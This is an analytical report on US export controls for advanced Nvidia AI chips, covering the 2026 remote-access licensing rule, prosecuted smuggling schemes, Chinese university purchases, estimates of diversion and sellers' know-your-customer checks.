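The destination question is settled because the cloud firm's parent is American, but the seller still has to consider the other questions. If the firm planned to combine this rack with several more and rent them all to a Chinese company, the separate control on remote access could require a licence.

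The start-up needs a licence because it is in Singapore and has no American parent, not because it has done anything suspicious. It would not need one if an American company bought it outright, but a 20 per cent stake held by an American venture capital fund would not be enough. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned as too burdensome, would have been easier for this buyer to satisfy than its replacement, because one rack is well within that rule's small-order exception.

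The Thai subsidiary would need a licence under the headquarters test even if the rack were going to Germany. Thailand's new status makes the requirement harder to miss, because a seller who overlooks the Chinese parent should still notice the Thai delivery address. The January 2026 policy doesn't help the subsidiary, because the chips are too fast to qualify.

### For and against licensing whole countries

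One argument for a country-wide licence is that a seller knows the delivery address but may not know who owns the buyer. A seller can see that a rack is going to Bangkok, while the real owner may be hidden behind several companies or a false declaration. A rule based on the buyer's headquarters works only if someone finds out where the headquarters is. A licence application also lets officials ask questions or refuse the sale before the chips leave, which matters because a rack is much harder to find once it has changed hands twice in another country.

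The burden falls mostly on buyers who would never have diverted chips. In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), an unnamed Thai technology industry source expects longer procurement times, delays to planned data centres, and more spending by operators on staff and systems for checking customers. Much of that extra spending, though, comes from the remote-access control and would remain if Thailand were removed from the list.

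According to the same source, Amazon, Microsoft and Google will gain an advantage in Thailand because they can use the exclusion for American companies and their Thai competitors cannot. A customer that wants the newest chips quickly may choose an American cloud for that reason alone. The US government can defend the difference by arguing that it can more easily investigate and punish American companies, but to a Thai operator it still looks like a trade preference. Chinese cloud providers in Thailand may respond by buying Chinese chips, which would leave them without American hardware but also help Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

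Diversion can also shift to countries that are not on the list. A smuggler who can no longer buy easily in Malaysia may set up a company in one of them, and BIS would have to notice before it could add that country. Requiring a licence worldwide would avoid this problem, but it would involve the kind of paperwork that led the government to drop the AI Diffusion Rule.

The New Matrix approval weakens the case for licensing more than any of these drawbacks does, because it suggests that an application can pass without officials learning much about the applicant. If reviewers handle applications from Singapore and Thailand the same way, licensing will delay honest buyers without stopping a well-prepared front company. A country-wide requirement is easier to justify if BIS has enough staff to check applicants' answers and visit the addresses they give.

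## Renting chips in data centres abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company's Thai subsidiary already needed a licence to buy a GB300 rack, but it could rent the same rack from a Thai operator without one. The rack would stay with the operator, and the subsidiary would send it data and instructions over the internet and receive the results. The EAR govern goods, software and technology, but BIS regarded computing time as a service, which the EAR did not cover.

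BIS took that position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It treated hosted software much the same way. A company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting it, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

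Both opinions are years older than the chip controls. Under them, Chinese developers could still train models after October 2022 on chips that they could not import. They also did not need a licence to bring the finished model home, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

### What was already unlawful

A rental could still break the rules if the customer took possession of the machines. If a Johor operator handed its servers over to a Chinese company to run as its own, the handover was an in-country transfer to a Chinese buyer and needed a licence. It can be hard to tell whether a tenant has taken possession when it reserves a whole hall of racks and sends its own engineers to work there.

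The purpose of the computing could also make a supplier liable. In May 2025, when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. A supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew both that the provider would train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider might also need a licence to use chips it already had for such work, as might Americans who supported it. The guidance posed much less risk to a supplier who knew only that the tenant was a Chinese internet company.

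BIS could also restrict rental through licence conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes one such condition in the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. The final recipient, for example a Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s, has to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties, such as companies on US restricted lists, cannot use the chips remotely.

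None of this amounted to a general control on renting. By June 2026 Congress was considering one, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give regulators wider authority over remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) advised data centre operators to prepare for such a control. BIS issued its own rule while the bill was still pending, relying on its existing authority over goods.

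### How section 744.24 works

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or computers containing them, if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The same applies to customers from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is close to its practical effect, although the rule still regulates the movement of chips.

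A server maker in San Jose therefore has to ask who will use the servers as well as who is buying them. Its liability depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, and being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. If the buyer's only announced customer is a Beijing AI company, the server maker cannot protect itself by declining to read the rental contract. The rule also covers indirect access, so the server maker is in the same position if a Singaporean reseller rents the servers and passes the computing time on to a Beijing company.

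The control can also apply long after the sale. A Johor operator might buy racks to serve Malaysian banks, lose those customers a year later and lease the racks to a company in Shenzhen. The operator would then need a licence, even though the racks had not moved. Morrison Foerster points out that this requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The EAR already count a change of end use within a country as a transfer, so BIS can restrict a rental contract without claiming to regulate services.

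Section 744.24 applies in every foreign country, including Germany and Japan. American cloud companies must also comply with it, because they are exempt only from the separate licence requirement for shipments to the five diversion-risk countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a Chinese company might get permission to rent GB300s that it would almost certainly not be allowed to buy.

Data centres in the United States are a large gap in the export controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Export rules do not apply to chips that stay in the country.

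### How much computing power is "significant"

The licence requirement begins above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the individual chips' ratings. Nvidia's specifications give these equivalents:

| GPU | TPP each | GPUs needed to exceed the threshold | As whole machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-GPU servers |
| B300 in a GB300 rack, FP4 figure | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |
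| B300 in a GB300 rack, FP8 figure | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |

The EAR use a chip's highest TPP, so the FP4 row applies to the GB300. Two racks have a combined TPP of 8.64 million, and three have 12.96 million.

A cluster just below the threshold is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 757 of those chips, the same run would have taken about five months. That is feasible but slow for a company competing with American laboratories, and newer models generally need much more computing.

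Large Chinese companies rent far more chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, which created TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud. Even if each chip had only the TPP of the slower H100, the total would be 47 times the new threshold. Renting on that scale was not in itself a violation at the time.

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Linked data centres are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two GB300 racks in Johor and one in Singapore would exceed the threshold if they worked as one system, but not if they were separate. The rule's summary refers to supplying "companies" in the plural, so an operator with several Chinese tenants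 would be wise to add their shares together too.

Linking chips matters more for training a model than for running a finished one. Chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, whereas a company can answer users' questions from many small sites that exchange little data with each other. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories could move training to China and keep running their models overseas, and this may be why.

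### Recommendation systems and existing customers

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption covers access used exclusively for this purpose and comes with reporting requirements. ByteDance could use a large Malaysian cluster to rank videos, but the cluster would lose the exemption if engineers also trained a chatbot on it. A data centre operator may find that hard to notice, because the same GPUs can do both jobs.

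Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An application still under review on that date may not be enough. BIS's ordinary review can take 90 days, so an operator that waited until December to apply could run out of time.

Operators that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This wording suits a rule about goods, because a data centre that received its chips years ago and still serves the same tenant is not obviously exporting or transferring anything. Threatening its next delivery may be more practical than penalising the existing service. Losing access to Nvidia would be serious for an operator that has to replace its GPUs every few years.

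### The dispute over past deployments

Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips through their foreign subsidiaries, but they could use the same chips without one by renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". In its press release for the rule, it described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

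Morrison Foerster argues that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If those deployments were unlawful, companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties for sales they made years ago. Otherwise, suppliers have to worry only about what they do from now on.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that the older law already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China, and that wording can lead to such a disagreement. If an independent Malaysian operator buys servers to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant, the buyer is Malaysian, but BIS could argue that the sale was for the tenant. A caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions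 a New York Times report of a case of this kind, in which a company called Speedmatrix was said to have operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. Whether a sale to such an operator needed a licence could depend on the contract, who controlled the machines and what the seller knew.

The suppliers seem to have the better argument where the operator was independent and kept control of the chips. BIS had said twice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and it left that position in place after it introduced the chip controls. Its phrase "logical extension" also suggests that the earlier controls did not cover renting. The suppliers' argument is much weaker where the operator existed only to hold chips for a Chinese company. The 90-day period doesn't settle the question, because giving companies time to apply for a licence does not excuse earlier sales.

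### What suppliers have done

Nvidia began limiting Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company's cloud partners had to meet a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. If Nvidia counts that quota in GPUs, a partner with 10,000 B300s could still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, about 24 times the threshold BIS announced a week later.

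Some sellers have since gone further than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers have told neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) they will get no chips if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule permits small rentals, recommender systems and anything BIS licenses. But a seller has little reason to allow these exceptions, because it has plenty of other buyers and cannot easily check how an operator divides up its machines.

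Nanos and colleagues collected reports that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused lending to such projects. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. The stopped shipments are not good evidence of the remote-access control's effect, because the new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours could explain them by itself.

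SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Business Times gives a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 of the GPUs for a year. A tenant exactly at the new threshold would pay about $12.6 million a year.

### Moonshot, Z.AI and Beijing's response

Two Chinese developers expect delays, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. Moonshot, which a White House official accused in July of using GB300s in Thailand, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Licences or small rentals could shorten the delay.

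Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late before the rule could have had much effect. Z.AI had planned to release it in November, and one of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new restrictions could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

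Z.AI has also looked for ways to manage with less computing. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If that proves true in practice, Z.AI can make up for some of the lost capacity, although the design would presumably achieve more on a larger cluster.

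China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. It did not specify them, EconoTimes reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised US export controls the same day and said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

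## How chips reach barred buyers through intermediaries, and how many do

To own restricted chips rather than rent them, a Chinese company without a licence needs someone else to buy them. American prosecutors have described many such purchases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* compares five cases involving 14 defendants in total. Some of the defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the details are still allegations.

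The cases follow a similar pattern. A company that looks like an ordinary customer orders the servers, and the paperwork names a false end user. The servers go first to a country where they need no licence, and then to China. The money often passes through another company before it reaches the seller.

### What the court records describe

A front company only has to look plausible until the goods ship. Prosecutors in Florida allege that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, bought GPUs for China, although it had never completed a property deal. According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), the US attorney in Houston said that Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, had "virtually no assets or resources". The Daily Signal describes a criminal complaint alleging that three people tried to order 750 servers by naming Thai companies as the buyers.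 Company registers and past accounts can expose a front by showing too little business to explain an order for millions of dollars' worth of servers.

The seller usually asks who will use the machines and where, to help it decide whether it needs a licence, so a smuggler has to lie at this point. In the Tampa case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) alleges falsified paperwork and fake contracts. The seller keeps the false end-user statement, which is dated and usually signed. If the servers turn up in China, investigators can use it as evidence that someone planned the deception before the goods left.

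Malaysia is the most common transit country in these cases. It appears in the Tampa indictment and in a California complaint against two Chinese nationals, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced separately. A shipment through a transit country can leave one customs record when it arrives and another when it departs. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for departure records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $268,000 on average, roughly the price of one server with eight GPUs.

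Searching customs data for Nvidia's product names finds chips only if the sender describes them truthfully. Houston prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. According to Dennis, Hao Global's shipments were described as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

Payments are harder to disguise, because banks keep records of who sent them. Dennis reports that Janford received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A buyer can avoid a direct transfer from China by paying through a company in the transit country, but that company's bank then has records too. Prosecutors can also use the payments to support money-laundering charges.

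Honest companies also buy through resellers, ship through Malaysia and pay through affiliates. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the goods went to China, or that the defendants meant them to go there, and that each defendant knew the destination.

### The EarthMade case

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A grand jury indicted Lui two days before his arrest, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

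Unlike Janford, EarthMade was a server dealer. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade's website offered many servers based on Super Micro machines and one Dell model. The Justice Department has not said who made the servers in the case. A manufacturer would have had less reason to question a large order from a Californian server dealer than one from an estate agent.

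According to prosecutors, Lui and his associates gave American manufacturers false documents that named permitted end users and destinations. They then allegedly shipped the servers to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to China needed a licence at the time, but exports to those countries did not. The first leg would be harder now, because servers for a Malaysian end user need a licence even if the reseller is American.

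*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that Lui allegedly sent to a manufacturer in January 2024. He and an associate allegedly arranged to ship the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the packing list, the servers contained GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. In March, an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

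The email could be strong evidence of where the servers went, because it came from someone accused of taking part, but it does not by itself prove that Lui knew. The packing list is better evidence of his knowledge if prosecutors can show that he read it, because he could then hardly argue that he thought the servers were uncontrolled.

EarthMade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. Kovar calls them shipping companies. If they mainly moved freight, prosecutors will presumably ask why they were paying for the cargo. The $176 million should not be added to the $300 million, because it may be payment for some of the same servers.

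The order for 27 servers allows a rough estimate of how many EarthMade shipped:

- $7.6 million ÷ 27 = about $281,000 per server
- $300 million ÷ $281,000 = about 1,070 servers

If each server had eight GPUs, 1,070 servers would hold about 8,500 GPUs. The Daily Signal described an order of 750 servers for about $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,320 servers. However, 150 of the 750 servers did not contain restricted chips, which may have lowered the average price. The number of servers could be lower than 1,070 if the $300 million includes a smuggler's mark-up.

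Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act and the EAR, smuggling goods out of the country, and conspiring to launder money. The maximum sentence is 20 years for each conspiracy charge and 10 years for the smuggling charge.

An FBI official said in the Justice Department's announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". In the account of the 27-server order, the recipient is only a "China-based buyer". Those could be the same customer, but prosecutors can show that the servers needed a licence without proving a sale to the government.

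### Universities that published their purchases

Some of the best evidence that restricted chips reach barred buyers comes from the buyers themselves. Chinese public universities publish procurement notices, and these can name the chip, the price and the supplier. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for Reuters. They include these purchases:

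| Buyer | Purchase | Price in yuan | Approximate dollars per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 61,500 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 36,100 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Server with 1 H100 | 355,000 | 49,900, including the server |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | 12,100 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 | 17,200 |
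| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 | 11,400 |

Northwestern Polytechnical researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought its two H200s in October 2026 for its management school, through a little-known Chinese supplier. Baptista also found five contracts under which the university rented computing power from Chinese companies. In January, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune and train AI models. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the university paid about $1.50 per chip-hour.

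Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s to most Chinese customers before the 2022 controls, and A800s and H800s until the 2023 revision, so a university that buys one now may be getting old stock. Nvidia told Reuters that an earlier set of tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions. Even if the chip is old stock, a reseller needs a licence to pass an American chip to a university on the Entity List.

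The argument does not work for the H200. Nvidia announced that chip after the 2023 revision and had not yet sold any to China under licence in late February 2026, according to *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The H200s in the January contracts had therefore probably entered China without a licence or were running in another country. The October purchase is harder to interpret because licensed H200s had reached China by then. The supplier might have obtained two from a lawful shipment, though it would still have needed a licence to sell them to Northwestern Polytechnical.

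Other reviews have found similar purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s in July 2025. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. According to C4ADS, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often part of much larger contracts with suppliers that had no clear credentials.

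Neither a tender nor an award proves that chips were delivered, but an award is better evidence because Chinese law requires the purchaser to check that the supplier can fulfil the order. A tender shows only what a university wants. OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026) describes attempts to buy or rent chips as well as the controls meant to stop them. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed by Nvidia as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

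The purchases in the table total only 20 chips. They show that a university with military ties can obtain restricted hardware, but they reveal little about the size of the total trade, because private companies do not have to publish procurement notices, even for large purchases.

### The market inside China

Smugglers often sell to Chinese distributors, who then sell to the final users. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui had been selling H100s, H200s and B200s, the last then among Nvidia's newest chips, according to Singh (2025). Once a distributor has split a shipment among several customers, an investigator who finds one server may learn little about the rest.

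Ferreira's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026) reports that a September 2026 press investigation valued the restricted chips sold to China at billions of dollars. That figure is consistent with the larger criminal cases, but "billions" could mean $2 billion or $20 billion, and the trade has gone on for several years.

The New York Times found in December 2026 that three companies had acquired nearly 400 servers, which went to Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The servers contained H100s, H200s and 28 Blackwell chips. Alice Huang is associated with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities have investigated over suspected smuggling. If most of the servers had eight GPUs, they held around 3,000 in total, far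 more than all the university purchases that C4ADS counted. Nvidia said it had followed the rules and would add stronger chip tracking.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody has a complete count. Investigators can add up the cases they know about, which gives a minimum, or try to estimate the hidden part of the trade. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist took the second approach in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Financial Times estimate from the same year appears in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. The most recent estimate is from Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

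| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | 2024 | Estimate from incomplete evidence | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
| Financial Times, in The Standard | Three months in 2025 | Sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals | At least $1 billion |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | Shipments identified in trade data | At least $13.4 million |
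| Dennis | Cases filed from November 2025 to October 2026 | Sum of the amounts in four prosecutions | About $974 million |
| Grunewald | November 2026 | Estimate of smuggled and remotely accessed chips together | Almost half of China's AI computing power |

The first two estimates are out of date because they describe the trade before the United States licensed H200 sales to China and required licences for shipments to Malaysia and its neighbours. The Financial Times figure covers only three months after the United States tightened the controls, so multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual total.

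C4ADS says its own figures "almost certainly understate" the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Dennis's total also doesn't reliably show how many chips reached China. It combines the value of servers in some cases with wire payments in another. The $160 million in the Hao Global case includes attempted exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The largest item, $510 million in the Super Micro case, is an allegation that no court has tested.

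Grunewald's latest estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, often lawfully at the time, so a large total could reflect a lot of renting and relatively little smuggling. Researchers have reported signs that Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for their models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but the developers could have used those chips in China or in Malaysia. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* still described the scale of the flow as unknown.

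### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has long played down the diversion of its chips. It told Reuters that the chips in the earlier tenders were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) sets Huang's two statements side by side.

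The weight of a rack has not been much of an obstacle to smuggling, because servers in the alleged schemes travelled as ordinary freight and a smuggler can choose a smaller machine with the same generation of GPU. Taiwanese prosecutors alleged in August 2026 that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

Nvidia also argued in 2025 that building data centres with smuggled products made little technical or financial sense, because it provided service and support only for authorised products. Smuggled servers are therefore probably more expensive to keep running. The university contracts and the reported black market suggest that some Chinese buyers accept the extra trouble, particularly if they cannot get a licence.

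The claim about a "negligible fraction" can be tested against Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $41.1 billion in data centre revenue for the quarter to July 2025, and the Financial Times estimate of $1 billion for a similar period is about 2.4 per cent of that. For 2024, the median estimate of 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.9 billion at $35,000 each, the price per GPU implied by EarthMade's order if each server had eight GPUs. That is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's $115.2 billion in data centre revenue for the financial year to January 2025. The low estimate of 10,000 chips would be 0.3 per cent, and 300,000 chips would be 9 per cent. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because server prices include parts that Nvidia does not sell.

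Smuggling therefore appears to account for a small share of Nvidia's revenue, unless the highest estimates are right, but even a small share can give a Chinese developer useful computing power. The $300 million in the EarthMade case is about 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the two financial years that roughly match 2023 and 2024. If that money bought 8,500 H100s and one company had them all, the company could have repeated the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in about two weeks.

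## Spotting diversion through seller checks, records, inspections and informants

A smuggler using a front company has to get past the seller before any official sees the order. The seller talks to the customer, reads the paperwork and decides whether to ship. If it ships, its legal exposure depends largely on what it knew.

### When a seller "knows"

Under the EAR, a person knows a fact if they are aware of "a high probability" that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness if the person ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided learning the facts. A sales manager who suspects that servers ordered for Kuala Lumpur are going to Shenzhen, and stops asking, may legally know where they are going.

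In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a stricter "reasonable person" standard, which could have caught a seller who failed to notice what a sensible one would have seen. The definition that BIS applied in 2025 still depended on high probability, so a seller who noticed nothing is in a better position than one who noticed and looked away. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export to China even if the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules, but a criminal conviction under ECRA requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

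The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out how sellers should handle suspicions in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. A seller that sees no warning sign, or "red flag", can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. Once a red flag appears, the seller has to make enquiries and then reassess all the information. If it still has concerns, it should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait. BIS usually treats a policy of telling sales staff not to discuss destinations with customers as an aggravating factor.

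The guidance does not change the EAR, so ignoring a red flag is not itself an offence, but it becomes evidence of knowledge if the sale turns out to be unlawful.

A company can also be liable for what its employees knew separately. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) examines the case of Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design tools. Cadence had sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and settled with BIS, at a total cost of $140 million.

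Clues about the customer were spread across Cadence. Sales staff in China wrote to the customer at university email addresses, and technicians installed hardware on university sites. Finance staff could find no credit history or online trace of the customer. Nobody alleged that Cadence's only export control officer knew any of this. The customer had signed a letter in January 2019 denying any prohibited use, but the letter did not protect Cadence. According to Carlson, prosecutors can combine what different employees knew to show what a company knew, but they cannot establish its intent that way.

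A server maker that learns after delivery that its machines went to China without a licence cannot legally repair or upgrade them, because the EAR prohibit suppliers from servicing an item they know was involved in a violation. A support request from an unexpected address can be a warning sign that machines were diverted.

### What BIS tells AI chip sellers to check

The general guidance was written for ordinary exports, and one of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 11 red flags and seven recommended checks for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

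BIS considers it a red flag if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or if its purchases rose sharply afterwards. An address is a red flag if it is a home, a virtual office, a law firm or premises shared with a company on a restricted list. Other red flags are that the seller cannot find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, or that the buyer's English website differs suspiciously from its website in another language.

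The most useful checks for AI servers concern the data centre, because a front company can register a name and build a website more easily than it can fake several megawatts of power. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends asking the site for a written statement that it has the equipment to run the servers and that the end user may operate there. It also recommends a visit by the seller or an independent auditor.

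A compliance officer who follows the guidance would ask:

- **Ownership:** Who owns the buyer, and who owns that company, up to the top of the chain?
- **Site:** At what address will the servers run, and does the operator of the building confirm it?
- **Power:** How many megawatts has the buyer reserved, and from what date?
- **Cooling:** How much heat can the site remove from each cabinet, and does it have liquid cooling if the servers need it?
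- **Use:** Who will use the chips, and will the buyer rent any of them to companies headquartered in China?

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave these questions more legal force by making "robust due diligence" on customers part of complying with the remote-access control.

### An order for 256 servers

Suppose the San Jose server maker receives an order in December 2026 for 256 servers with eight B300 GPUs each. The buyer, a company in Manila, says it will rent computing time to Philippine businesses. The Philippines is not one of the five diversion-risk countries, so the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement. At the price per server in the EarthMade order, which was for older machines, 256 servers would cost about $72 million.

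Nvidia gives the power consumption of its own eight-GPU model as about 14 kilowatts. The order therefore needs about 3.6 megawatts for the servers, and perhaps 4.8 with cooling and other overheads. The compliance officer puts together this file:

| Question | Answer | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| When did the buyer register? | March 2026 | Needs an explanation, though many honest cloud companies are new |
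| Who owns it? | A Singapore holding company whose owner it will not name | The seller cannot tell whether the sale needs a licence |
| Where will the servers go? | To a freight forwarder, with the installation address "to follow" | The place of use is unknown |
| How much power is available? | A letter from a Manila data centre confirms 1 megawatt | Enough for about 70 servers at most |
| How much heat can each cabinet handle? | 8 kilowatts | Less than one server produces |
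| Who will use them? | "Local businesses", but the buyer will not rule out Chinese tenants | The remote-access control may apply |
| Who will install them? | The buyer declines installation and support | Unusual for a first large order |
| Who is paying? | A Hong Kong trading company, in full and in advance | Needs an explanation |

The unnamed owner, the missing installation address and the lack of power should stop the order. Without the owner's name, the seller cannot apply the headquarters test. The missing address and lack of power suggest that most of the servers are going somewhere other than the data centre that wrote the letter. The other facts could have innocent explanations, since a new company may not have a record yet and its parent company may pay its bills.

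Suppose also that a sales engineer wrote in a chat that "the Shenzhen team" would configure the machines. The compliance officer has not seen the message, but officials could still attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company.

The officer should hold the whole order and ask for the missing facts. Shipping only the 70 servers that the site can power would still leave the owner unknown. If the buyer names a parent in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence. If the buyer names a different owner and produces a letter from a larger data centre, the officer should ask why the story changed and send someone to look at the site.

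BIS's guidance also recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but this site would fall below that figure even if it could run the whole order. The guidance predates the remote-access control, and a Chinese tenant would exceed that control's threshold by renting little more than a tenth of these servers. A seller that relied on the 10-megawatt figure would miss many of the data centres that the control covers.

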